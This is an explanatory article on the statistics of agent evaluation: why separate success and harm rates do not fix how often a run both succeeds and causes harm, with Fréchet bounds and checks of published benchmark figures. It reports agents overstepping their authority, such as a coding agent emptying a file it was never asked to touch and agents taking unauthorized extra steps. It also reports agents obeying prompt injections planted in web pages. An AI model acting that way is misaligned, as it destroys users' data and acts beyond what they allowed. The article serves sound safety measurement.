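# Bounding the Joint Probability of Task Success and Harm for AI Agents from Separate Success and Harm Rates

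## Why a success rate and a harm rate do not say how often both happen

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending email and filling in web forms. People who evaluate agents often publish two figures. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the user asked. The harm rate is the share in which it caused damage that the user did not ask for. The share of attempts in which the agent did both is the joint probability of success and harm, and the two rates alone are not enough to calculate it.

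Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, of which 900 succeed and 50 cause harm. All 50 harms could fall among the successes:

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Failure | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Or all 50 could fall among the failures:

| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Failure | 50 | 50 | 100 |
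| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Both agents have the same totals. But 50 of the first agent's 900 successes (one in 18) involve harm, while the second agent does harm only when it fails, in half of its failures. Someone who knows only "90% success, 5% harm" cannot tell which of these agents they have. Real evaluations can come close to the first table. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a user's workspace, agents still completed the task in 4,344 of the 4,461 unsafe attempts.

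### One missing number

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The evaluator gives each run two yes-or-no scores, one for whether the agent accomplished the task and one for whether it caused harm. Each score is assigned without regard to the other, so a run can be both successful and harmful. Neither score records degree, so a run that wipes a scratch file counts the same as one that wipes a customer database if the evaluator's definition of harm covers both.

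Here, the probability p that a run succeeds is 0.9, and the probability q that a run causes harm is 0.05. Statisticians call p and q marginal probabilities because they appear in the margins of the table, and each describes one event by itself. The joint probability, r, is the probability that the same run both succeeds and causes harm. It is 0.05 in the first table and 0 in the second.

Two yes-or-no scores allow four outcomes, and their probabilities follow from p, q and r:

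| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | harmful success: r | safe success: p − r | p |
| Failure | harmful failure: q − r | safe failure: 1 − p − q + r | 1 − p |
| Total | q | 1 − q | 1 |

Some papers use other names for these cells. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, has the same four outcomes but uses "unsafe" instead of "harmful". *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) abbreviates the outcomes to pairs of letters, such as S-S for success-safe and F-U for failure-unsafe.

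Once p and q are known, r determines the rest of the table. The four cells must add up to 1, which leaves three free numbers, and knowing p and q reduces that to one. If r is 0.03, the 1,000 runs contain 30 harmful successes, and subtraction gives 870 safe successes, 20 harmful failures and 80 safe failures. Any of the other cells would work as well as r, so if an evaluator reports the safe success rate along with p and q, readers can work out the whole table.

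In the example, any whole number of harmful successes from 0 to 50 produces a valid table. That makes 51 different tables behind one pair of published rates. (For other values of p and q, the lowest and highest possible r come from a short formula, the Fréchet bounds.)

### Why multiplying is an assumption

Multiplying the success rate by the harm rate gives the rate of harmful successes only if success and harm are independent, meaning that knowing whether a run succeeded doesn't help in guessing whether it did harm. With a success rate of 0.9 and a harm rate of 0.05, the product is 0.045, or 45 harmful successes in 1,000 runs. Harm then occurs in 5% of the successes (45 of 900) and 5% of the failures (5 of 100).

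Any other value of r means that success and harm are dependent. The dependence is positive (r > pq) when harm is more common among successes than among all runs, and negative (r < pq) when it is less common. The first of the two opening tables shows positive dependence and the second shows negative dependence. The rates 0.9 and 0.05 alone are not evidence for independence over either kind of dependence. Multiplying them assumes that the agent's successes and harms are independent, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

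UBC MDS's *Lecture 3*, data science teaching notes from the University of British Columbia, shows how far the product of two rates can be from the rate at which both events happen. In its example, 10% of ships arriving at a port request four gangs of workers to unload them, and 10% of ships stay for five days. Multiplying the rates suggests that 1% of ships do both. But a ship with more gangs may well leave sooner, and in the joint distribution the notes use, the figure is 0.002%, five hundred times smaller. The notes also give a simpler example, in which two independent fair coins both land heads a quarter of the time, while two fair coins that always match both land heads half the time. Each coin is fair in both cases, so no amount of data on single coins could distinguish them.

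There are reasons to expect an agent's success and harm to be correlated, but the correlation could be positive or negative. An agent that persists despite every obstacle may finish more tasks and also cause more harm, while one that loses track of its task halfway through may fail and still cause harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets, found runs of both kinds: some agents did the job and then took extra "helpful" steps that nobody had authorized, and others missed the goal and still changed records they should have left alone. One agent can do both on different tasks, so it is hard to guess even whether multiplying the two rates will overestimate or underestimate how often success and harm occur together.

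### Frequencies and forecasts

So far p and q have been frequencies over many runs. They can also be forecasts about a single action. Say an agent asks permission to restructure a company's database, and a forecaster (a person or another model) gives a 0.9 chance that the change will work and a 0.05 chance that it will do damage. The agent will do this once, and the result will fall in exactly one of the four cells.

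The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates these two uses. One is a physical concept that applies to systems in the world regardless of what anyone thinks about them, and long-run frequency is one account of it. The other is a degree of confidence. The table holds for both, provided that the forecaster's degrees of confidence obey the rules of probability. For a forecast, r is the forecaster's confidence that the change will both work and do damage.

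If the success and harm rates are frequencies measured over past runs, and the records survive, r can be found by counting the runs that both succeeded and caused harm. For a forecast about a single proposed action, there are no runs to count, so the forecaster has to estimate r as a third judgement. A measured frequency can serve as a forecast only if the proposed action is enough like the past runs, so an agent that caused harm in 5% of them does not necessarily have a 5% chance of causing harm this time.

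### Why the two rates come from separate places

If an evaluator scores success and harm on the same runs and records both scores for each run, r is easy to compute. Often no such record exists, partly because the two tests require different preparation. To test for success, a benchmark's author describes the result the agent should produce and checks for it. To test for harm, the author must also decide what the agent may not touch. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives every task an explicit list of permitted changes, which a test of completion alone would not need, and compares each change the agent made with that list, separately from checking the goal.

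Safety evaluations have this gap too. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *VERIHARM-BENCH* that earlier work on unintended harm mostly tested whether harm occurred, often with no way to check whether the agent had also done what the user wanted. A script can check whether a program gives the right output, but to find harm, evaluators have often had a person or a strong model read the record of the agent's actions.

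Developers also tend to publish success and harm results separately. OpenAI, for instance, describes its tests of GPT-6 Astra for destructive actions, such as data loss and unauthorized transactions, in an overview devoted to safety. Many developers publish no harm figure. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them and reported capability benchmark results for 9, often without corresponding safety results. It also found that only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents had any published safety evaluation of the agent's own actions. A reader who wants both p and q may therefore have to take them from separate documents, written by different teams about different tasks.

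Even a single team with a single set of runs can lose r, simply by publishing the two totals and leaving out the pairing.

### A harmful success, and why users miss it

Chen and colleagues give a small, concrete example of an agent that succeeds and does harm in the same run. A user asks a coding agent for a script that appends file2.txt to file1.txt and renumbers all the lines. The script must also work when run repeatedly, without appending content it has already merged. The agent's script appends the text, renumbers the lines, and then empties file2.txt. A second run has nothing left to append, so the script meets the requirement, but it has erased the contents of a file that the user never asked it to change.

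The task test then compares file1.txt with the expected result and passes. The harm test checks whether file2.txt has lost its contents and records a harm. Improving the task test would not have caught this, because file1.txt is correct. The agent did what the user had asked by emptying the source file, so the harm was not an accidental side effect. On the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built to provoke such cases, four frontier agents ended more than half of their runs in harmful success.

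In an office example from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user tells an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. An agent that picks one and forwards it may pass a check of the final state, even though it did not know which email the user meant and cannot take back what it sent.

The user who asked for the merged file sees a correct file1.txt and has little reason to open file2.txt. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how people check work that looks finished. Its 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent wrote code with a defect that the visible checks did not catch, and the instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants left the defect in place in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those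 43 they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants readily found the fault when a check visibly failed, but their alertness seems to have worn off quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these counts come from few participants.

These defects were in the code the user had requested, so in the terms used here the runs were failures that looked like successes. Damage to another file would probably be even harder to spot, since a careful review of the requested code might miss it, though the experiment did not test this. If the pattern holds for such damage, users are less likely to notice the harms in the first opening table than those in the second. The first agent's 50 harms all come with finished work, while the second agent's 50 all come with a failure, which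 gives the user a reason to check for other problems.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about scenarios in which an agent departs from what its user wanted. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, though the study did not measure how often people actually notice them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers one reason why noticing would be hard. A person who approves an agent's actions has to follow a plan of many steps while guarding against unintended outcomes, and current interfaces give little support for doing both. Mittal and colleagues also cite earlier work by Pochampally and colleagues, in which people often regretted delegating a task when the agent had overstepped its authority, even if they rated the task a success.

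## Checking that the published success and harm rates belong together

The Fréchet bounds place r between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). They hold only if p and q are margins of one table, meaning that both rates were calculated from the same runs. But the formula gives a range for any two numbers between 0 and 1, so the range from a mismatched pair looks no different from a valid one.

### The same agent on the same tasks

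An agent is a model plus its prompts, tools, settings and any guardrail, and changing any of these can change either rate. In *HarmonyGuard*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a web agent with and without a guardrail on tasks where a page contained planted instructions (prompt injection). When these instructions were visible on GitHub pages, the unguarded agent followed the security policy in 57.1% of tasks and the guarded agent followed it in all of them. Pairing the unguarded agent's success rate with the guarded agent's harm rate would not describe either agent.

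Success and harm rates published under the same product name may still not belong together, because harm rates can differ between variants of a model and between reasoning effort settings. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) lists three variants of GPT-5.6, with prompt injections succeeding within 15 attempts 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models navigate simulated city streets. Raising the reasoning effort above each provider's default barely changed how often the models arrived (94.1% of runs, then 94.8%), but collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run.

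The success and harm rates also have to cover the same tasks. *BeSafe-Bench* takes tasks from existing benchmarks and uses GPT-5 to rewrite them so that they may lead the agent into harm. Its web agent completed fewer of the rewritten tasks than of the originals, so a success rate from the original benchmark would be too high to pair with the new harm rate. The web results also exclude GitLab and a map service because both kept malfunctioning, but a success rate published elsewhere may well include them.

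### The same unit and the same denominator

Both p and q are probabilities per run, but published harm rates often use a smaller unit. On rules against improvised actions and invented data, the unguarded agent of Chen, Hu and colleagues complied in 87.6% of tasks but with 95.0% of individual policy entries. The per-task figure gives a harm rate of 12.4%, while the per-entry figure would give 5.0%. The rates differ because a task can have several entries, and breaking one makes the whole run a violation.

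Those tasks come from *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), which also reports a "risk ratio", the number of violations divided by the number of policies. It differs from q because a run with four violations counts four times. The 40.7 collisions per run in *RT-SAFE* are an average count, not a probability. An average count still puts an upper bound on q, since at most 5% of runs can have any violations if the average is 0.05 per run, but the bound is useless once the average passes 1.

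Success rates have the same problem. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate per run was 72.6%, but its rate per task, counting only tasks where it succeeded all three times, was 53.4%.

Tests of prompt injection add another unit, the attack attempt. According to Schneier on Security, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts worked 20.0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Pairing that success rate with an injection rate gives an upper limit on r of either 3.1% or 20.0%, depending on which injection rate is used. The tasks also differ, which is a worse problem. Neither injection rate can be safely converted into the other. If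 the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would work about 38% of the time, nearly double the measured rate. The measured rate is probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

Success and harm rates can also have different denominators even when they use the same unit. Levy and colleagues note that roughly 38% of completed tasks broke at least one policy. This is the harm rate among successes, r/p, so multiplying it by the completion rate of 24.3% gives r, about 9%. A reader who mistook the 38% for q could conclude only that r lies between 0 and 24.3%.

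### What counts as harm

One evaluator may count forbidden actions that the agent only attempted, another may count any broken rule, and another may count only damage that occurred. *BeSafe-Bench* counts only actions that visibly changed the environment, so an agent that tries to leak a file and fails is counted as safe. Levy and colleagues count broken rules. If a rule requires the agent to ask before deleting a customer record, an agent that deletes one without asking breaks the rule, even if the user wanted that record deleted.

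Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report attempted violations separately from completed ones in *The Verifier Tax*. In some of their customer-service agents, a verifier reviews each proposed action and can reject it. They report how many runs had at least one rejection and, separately, whether a violation went through. A run can count in both measures, because after three unsuccessful tries in one turn the system lets the last proposal through.

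The number of policies also matters. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, agents completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when one policy applied and 7.1% when five or more did. More policies give an agent more ways to violate one, though tasks with many policies may also be harder to finish.

A mismatch of this kind doesn't always make the calculation useless. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and breaks a rule in 30%. Then between 20% and 30% of runs both succeed and break a rule. If all real damage involves a broken rule, at most 30% of runs can both succeed and do damage. The 20% lower limit doesn't apply to damage, because it's possible that none of the broken rules led to any. If the published harm rate measures real damage instead, the lower limit calculated from it also holds for runs that succeed and break a rule, but the upper limit does not.

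### What the usual metrics reveal

The best-known metric that combines success and harm is completion under policy, which Levy and colleagues introduced in 2024. A run counts only if the agent finishes the task and breaks no policy, so the metric is the safe success rate, p − r. Other papers have since published this rate in various combinations with the success and harm rates, and what a reader can work out depends on which rates are published.

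| Published for the same runs | What it fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and safe success rate (Levy and colleagues; Sah and colleagues; Xu and colleagues) | p and r | q, from r up to 1 − p + r |
| Success rate and harm rate | p and q | r, within the Fréchet bounds |
| Success rate, harm rate and safe success rate (Chen, Hu and colleagues) | all four outcomes | nothing |
| A "success" rate that already excludes harm, and a harm rate (Yuan and colleagues) | safe success and q | how many harmful runs completed the task |
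| Success rate and average number of violations | p | q and r |

With the first combination, r is the success rate minus the rate of success without harm. The three agents in *ST-WebAgentBench* averaged 24.3% completion and 15.0% completion under policy, so r is 9.3%. The harm rate q could be anywhere from 9.3%, if every failed run was harmless, to 85.0%, if every failed run broke a policy. This range is narrower when the success rate is higher, because fewer runs fail. In *RT-SAFE*, the models reached their destination in 94.4% of runs and did so without a collision, hazard or traffic violation in 0.7%, so r is 93.7% and q is between 93.7% and 99.3%.

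*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these combinations in one table comparing ways for an agent to learn reusable skills. For *ST-WebAgentBench* tasks in SuiteCRM, a customer-management program, the table gives success and completion under policy. The agent without learned skills had 20.5% success and 5.1% completion under policy. With the paper's method, it had 36.1% and 26.9%, so harmful successes fell from 15.4% of runs to 9.2% while total successes rose. For WASP, a set of prompt-injection tasks, the table gives success and attack success. The paper's method had 85.0% success and 2.5% attack success, so r is between 0 and 2.5%. An older method had 52.5% and 77.5%, which add up to 130%, so between 30% and 52.5% of its runs both completed the user's task and obeyed the attacker.

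All three rates together determine the whole table, and completion minus completion under policy gives r. Chen, Hu and colleagues call this difference "violation", so a reader looking for a violation rate to use as q could easily use r by mistake.

In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan and colleagues count a run as a success only if the model reaches every goal and never breaks a safety constraint. A violation rules out success even if the model later corrects it. No run can therefore both succeed and cause harm, so r is zero by definition. Putting this success rate into the Fréchet formula is a mistake that the result doesn't reveal. Across all 12 models, 1,024 of 2,628 runs succeeded (39.0%) and 296 broke a constraint (11.3%), so the formula would allow r to be as high as 11.3%.

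It is more useful to know how often a model completed the procedure and also broke a constraint. The paper's breakdown of failures lists 20 runs that met every goal but lost credit for a violation, which is a joint probability of 0.8%. Adding them back gives 1,044 completed runs, a completion rate of 39.7%. Without that breakdown, a reader would know only that between 0 and 296 of the 296 violating runs had completed the procedure.

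### Faults that addition can find

When a paper publishes the shares of all four outcomes, they should add up to 100%, and the two success shares should add up to the success rate, apart from rounding in the last digit. *BeSafe-Bench* gives all of these numbers for 13 agents, but in three rows of its main table the sums are off by much more than rounding would allow. The figures below are percentages.

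| | Success rate | Safety rate | Safe success | Safe failure | Harmful success | Harmful failure | Four outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, a robot-control model | 49.81 | 58.52 | 30 | 28.52 | 19.81 | 51.67 | 130 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview on a phone | 25.58 | 79.17 | 19.17 | 60 | 7.5 | 13.33 | 100 |
| GPT-5 on a phone | 23.68 | 68 | 17.33 | 50.67 | 6.67 | 25.33 | 100 |

For OpenVLA, the success rate and the safety rate both agree with the first three outcomes. Only the harmful-failure rate is inconsistent with them, and the outcomes would total exactly 100% if it were 21.67%. The most likely explanation is a mistyped first digit. Adding the two harmful outcomes as printed gives a harm rate of 71.48%. With a success rate of 49.81%, r would then have to be between 21.29% and 49.81%, which excludes the table's own value of 19.81%. Calculating the harm rate from the safety rate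 instead gives 41.48% and a range for r of 0 to 41.48%, which includes the table's value.

In the GPT-4-1106-Preview row, the four outcomes add up to 100%, but the success cells add up to 26.67%, not the reported 25.58%. The two success rates seem to have different denominators. The outcomes match 23, 72, 9 and 16 runs out of 120, which makes 32 successes, while 25.58% matches 33 out of 129. A separate table of phone results gives the share of fully correct tasks as 23.91%, which is 33 out of 138. The GPT-5 row has the same mismatch. Its success cells add up to 24.00% (18 out of 75), but the reported rate is 23.68% (18 out of 76), and the phone table gives 13.04% (18 out of 138). These counts are inferred from the percentages, but they fit to the second decimal place and suggest that *BeSafe-Bench* dropped some runs before calculating the rates in its main table.

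The bounds hardly change in the phone rows. For GPT-4-1106-Preview, the harm rate is 20.83%, and r lies between 0 and 20.83% whichever success rate goes into the formula. For GPT-5, the upper limit moves only from 23.68% to 24%. The choice of success rate matters more when r is calculated by subtraction. For GPT-4-1106-Preview, subtracting the safe success rate from the published success rate gives 6.41% for r, while the table gives 7.5%.

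The missing runs are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. If GPT-5 really attempted 138 tasks and the main table classifies only 75 of them, 24 as harmful, then its harm rate over all 138 could be anywhere from 17% to 63%, depending on how many of the other 63 runs were harmful. The two models' success rates would also differ more than the published ones do. The published rates are 25.58% for GPT-4-1106-Preview and 23.68% for GPT-5, but out of 138 tasks, GPT-4-1106-Preview would have completed 24% and GPT-5 only 13%.

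A similar check works for rates averaged over several sites, because the same mix of runs has to explain every overall rate. The *SkillHarness* results for the agent without skills fail this check. Its success rates were 17.4% on GitLab, 20.5% on SuiteCRM and 17.5% overall, which would require about 97% of runs to be on GitLab. Its rates of completion under policy were 17.4%, 5.1% and 14.2%, which would require about 74%. Subtracting one overall rate from the other therefore gives an unreliable r, and the figures for each site are safer to use.

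### Success on ordinary tasks, harm on hostile ones

Developers often measure success on ordinary tasks and harm on tasks where someone is trying to make the agent misbehave. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, commonly have this split. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, found Fable 5's 29.3% success rate on FrontierCode Diamond, a coding test, on page 256. The 0.41% success rate for prompt-injection attacks on coding is on page 95. In its summary of the card, Anthropic describes the agentic safety tests as tests of vulnerability to malicious attacks. Anthropic's later cards for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September also put malicious use and prompt injection under agentic safety.

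The published rates for Opus 5 show how misleading such a pair can be. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the model scored 90.8% on agentic search, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Putting 90.8% and 0% into the formula gives r = 0. But the 0% measures how often planted instructions succeeded, not how often a search agent does damage by its own mistake in ordinary use.

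The bounds can also fail in the other direction. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of ordinary runs and causes harm in 60% of hostile ones. The formula puts r between 50% and 60%. But if the agent never does harm on ordinary tasks, and always abandons the user's task when it follows an attacker, then harmful success never happens in either setting and the true r is zero. The lower limit of 50% comes from adding the two rates and subtracting 100%, which is valid only when both rates describe the same runs.

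A valid calculation treats the two settings separately and then mixes them. If a share h of deployed runs are hostile, then

r = (1 − h) × r(ordinary) + h × r(hostile).

On hostile runs, the evaluator knows the harm rate but not the success rate. If the agent never finishes its task under attack, r(hostile) is zero, and if it always finishes, r(hostile) equals the hostile harm rate. So if 10% of runs are hostile and the agent above does no harm on ordinary tasks, its overall r is between 0 and 6%. Measuring the success rate on hostile runs would narrow this range. If that rate were 70%, between 30% and 60% of hostile runs would be harmful successes, and the overall r would be between 3% and 6%.

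For ordinary runs, by contrast, the evaluator knows the success rate but not the harm rate. We again assume that 10% of Fable 5's runs are hostile (an invented figure, since the true share depends on where the agent works) and that the test rates carry over to deployment. Hostile runs then contribute at most 0.1 × 0.41%, or 0.041%, to r. If "harm" means only harm from planted instructions, ordinary runs contribute none, so the upper limit for r is 0.041%, a tenth of what the naive formula gives.

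If "harm" includes damage that the agent does unprompted, any of its successes on ordinary tasks might be harmful. Those successes make up 0.9 × 29.3% of all runs, so the upper limit rises to 26.4%. If the harm rate on ordinary tasks were measured at 1%, the upper limit would fall to 0.94%, nearly all of it from those tasks. For this broader kind of harm, testing for harm on ordinary coding tasks could therefore tighten the range far more than a still lower injection rate would.

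### When deployment is close to the test

Even if p and q come from the same runs, the agent's users may not behave like the test. Suppose that no event's probability differs between test and deployment by more than some number ε. Statisticians call the largest such difference the total variation distance. Harmful success is itself an event, so its probability in deployment is within ε of r in the test. Since r in the test lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q), the deployment value lies between

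max(0, p + q − 1) − ε and min(p, q) + ε,

cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. Sampling error in p and q comes on top of this.

With a success rate of 90% and a harm rate of 30%, r in the test is between 20% and 30%. If ε is 5 percentage points, the range for deployment is 15% to 35%, and both ends are possible. At the low end of the test range, 20% of runs are harmful successes and none are safe failures, so turning 5 points of harmful success into safe failure lowers r to 15%. At the high end, 30% are harmful successes and 60% are safe successes, so turning 5 points of safe success into harmful success raises r to 35%.

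The condition has to cover every event, including harmful success. If a reader knows only that the success rate and the harm rate each shift by at most 5 points, both rates could fall, to 85% and 25%, which would lower the lower limit to 10%. That limit then moves by 2ε instead of ε.

Sometimes the evaluator can work out ε from what they know about deployment. If 95% of deployed runs are like the test runs and 5% are of an entirely new kind, the new runs can change the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, so ε is at most 0.05. Without such knowledge, a steady success rate is not enough to show that ε is small.

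The rate of harmful success can change much more between two settings than the success rate does. Xu and colleagues ran the same models on the same hard routes twice, once with the simulated city paused while the model was thinking and once with the city moving in real time. In the moving city, success rose from 91.3% to 94.1%, but safe success fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, so harmful success rose from 71.5% to 93.4%. The instructions to the models differed a little between the two versions, so the moving city may not explain the whole change. Still, an evaluator who tested in the paused city and deployed in the moving one would have needed an ε of at least 21.9 points, even though the success rate changed by only 2.8 points.

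## Computing the range of possible joint probabilities

If an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and causes harm in 30% of all its runs, at most 10% of runs can be harmful failures, because only 10% are failures. At least 20% of runs must therefore be harmful successes. Harmful successes can't exceed 30% of runs, because only 30% of runs are harmful. The joint probability r is therefore between 0.2 and 0.3. The Fréchet bounds generalize this argument to any success and harm rates.

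### Deriving the two limits

None of the four outcomes can have a negative probability, and each outcome therefore puts a condition on r:

| Outcome | Probability | Condition on r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful success | r | r ≥ 0 |
| Safe success | p − r | r ≤ p |
| Harmful failure | q − r | r ≤ q |
| Safe failure | 1 − p − q + r | r ≥ p + q − 1 |

The four probabilities must also add up to 1, but they do so for any r, because r cancels out of the sum. That leaves two conditions that limit r from below and two that limit it from above:

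max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ r ≤ min(p, q).

In *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, Yule derives the same limits from counts and warns that the condition from the last row is "perhaps a little less obvious, and is occasionally forgotten". Leaving it out for the agent above would give a range of 0 to 0.3 for r, even though at least a fifth of the agent's runs are harmful successes.

The formula also works on counts. If an agent makes N runs, of which S succeed and H cause harm, the number that do both is between max(0, S + H − N) and min(S, H). For example, if 970 of 1,000 runs succeed and 50 cause harm, between 20 and 50 do both.

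### Why no better formula exists

The argument so far shows that r cannot lie outside the range. Every value inside the range is also possible. To show this, we can represent each run as a point chosen uniformly at random on a line of length 1. We mark a stretch of length p as "success" and a stretch of length q as "harm". Wherever we place the two stretches, a run succeeds with probability p and causes harm with probability q, and r is the length of their overlap. Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds* describes a demon who places the stretches to make the overlap as small or as large as possible.

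The overlap is largest when both stretches start at 0. The shorter one then lies entirely inside the longer one, so r = min(p, q).

The overlap between success and harm is smallest when they sit at opposite ends of the line from 0 to 1. Success then covers 0 to p, and harm covers 1 − q to 1. If p is no greater than 1 − q, the two stretches do not overlap and the joint probability r is 0. Otherwise they overlap from 1 − q to p, so r is p + q − 1. With a success rate of 0.9 and a harm rate of 0.3, the overlap runs from 0.7 to 0.9, so the lower limit is 0.2.

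Both limits are therefore sharp, meaning that for each one, some possible agent has exactly that r. The values in between are possible too, because as the demon slides the harm stretch from the left end of the line to the right end, the overlap shrinks continuously from its largest value to its smallest. To get r = 0.26 in the example, the demon puts the harm stretch between 0.64 and 0.94.

Fréchet (1940), in *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'événements associés à certaines probabilités*, used the same line for any number of events. For any nonnegative cell probabilities that add up to 1, the line can be cut into pieces of those lengths, and the piece where the point falls determines which events happen. Every r between the two limits gives four such probabilities, so an agent with the published p and q could have any such r.

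*Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the standard names for the two extreme arrangements, comonotone for the one with the most overlap and countermonotone for the one with the least. If an agent succeeds more often than it does harm, every harmful run in the comonotone arrangement is also a success. In the countermonotone arrangement, a successful run can be harmful only if every failed run is harmful too.

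Nothing in the proof makes one value in the range more likely than another, so the midpoint is not an estimate of r.

### The width of the range

The width is the upper limit minus the lower one. Each limit is one of two candidates, which makes four possible differences:

- p − 0 = p
- q − 0 = q
- p − (p + q − 1) = 1 − q
- q − (p + q − 1) = 1 − p

The upper limit is the smaller of its candidates and the lower limit is the larger of its own, so the width is the smallest of the four differences:

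width = min(p, q, 1 − p, 1 − q).

The range of possible joint probabilities is at most 0.5 wide, and it is that wide only when both rates are 50%. Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, plot the range for every pair of probabilities on a square. It is widest at the centre and shrinks to zero width at the edges.

An agent that usually succeeds and seldom does harm has a large p and a large 1 − q, so the width of the range is the smaller of the harm rate q and the failure rate 1 − p. If all the harm starts among the successes, we can move it to the failures one run at a time until no harm is left to move or every failure is harmful.

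| Success rate p | Harm rate q | Lowest r | Highest r | Width | Set by | Independence value pq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | q | 0.00099 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | q | 0.045 |
| 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 − p | 0.0485 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | q and 1 − p | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1 − p | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 − q | 0.42 |
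| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | p | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | all four | 0.25 |

The lower limit is above zero when p + q exceeds 1, which means harm is more common than failure. The pair (0.8, 0.2) is at that threshold. The ranges for (0.9, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.6) are both 0.05 wide, but the first agent may never produce a harmful success, while the second does so in at least 55% of its runs.

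If the harm rate stays at 5% while the success rate rises from 95% to 97% and then 99%, the lower limit on the joint probability rises from 0 to 2% and then 4%, because fewer of the harmful runs can be failures. The upper limit stays at 5%.

The upper limit falls only when the smaller of the two rates falls. Mueller and Pearl illustrate this with a drug trial in which 10% of patients survive with the treatment and 10% survive without it. The treatment seems to have no effect, but up to 10% of patients could be people who would die with it and survive without it. Guaranteeing that this share is below 5% would require one of the two probabilities in the formula to be below 5%. Few people would deploy an agent that succeeds less than 1% of the time, so in practice guaranteeing that r is below 1% requires a harm rate below 1%.

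Published rates are also uncertain, if only because of rounding. Raising p or q never lowers either limit, so when each rate is known only to within an interval, the low ends give the lower limit and the high ends give the upper limit. For the pair (0.97, 0.05), the range is 0.02–0.05 if the rates are exact and 0–0.06 if each could be off by up to one percentage point. A lower limit only slightly above zero is therefore weak evidence that harmful successes occur.

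### The other three outcomes

Subtracting r from p gives the range for safe success, and the other two outcomes follow in the same way. The last two columns give the results for two pairs from the table above.

| Outcome | Lowest | Highest | p = 0.9, q = 0.05 | p = 0.97, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful success | max(0, p + q − 1) | min(p, q) | 0 to 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Safe success | max(0, p − q) | min(p, 1 − q) | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
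| Harmful failure | max(0, q − p) | min(q, 1 − p) | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.03 |
| Safe failure | max(0, 1 − p − q) | min(1 − p, 1 − q) | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.03 |

All four ranges have the same width because a change in r changes every cell by the same amount. Harmful success and safe failure rise together while the other two outcomes fall, so a reader can't combine the worst values from every row. For the pair (0.9, 0.05), 5% harmful success and 5% harmful failure are each possible, but together they would make the harm rate 10%, twice the published rate.

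The ranges for safe success can show which of two agents has the higher rate even when r is unknown for both. With the *SkillHarness* rates for prompt-injection tasks, safe success is between 82.5% and 85.0% for the paper's method and between 0% and 22.5% for the older one. So the paper's method completed tasks without obeying the attacker at least 60 percentage points more often, whatever the two values of r were.

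### De Morgan, Boole, Fréchet and Hoeffding

Mueller and Pearl trace the formula to Charles Stanhope, who wrote an unfinished manuscript on logic between 1800 and 1815 and built a device called the Demonstrator. Its user slid a pane of red glass over a grey wooden slide, each set to one of the two proportions, and read the answer from the dark red overlap. Sliding the glass in from the side opposite the wood gave the lower limit, and sliding it in from the same side gave the upper limit, much as the demon does with the line.

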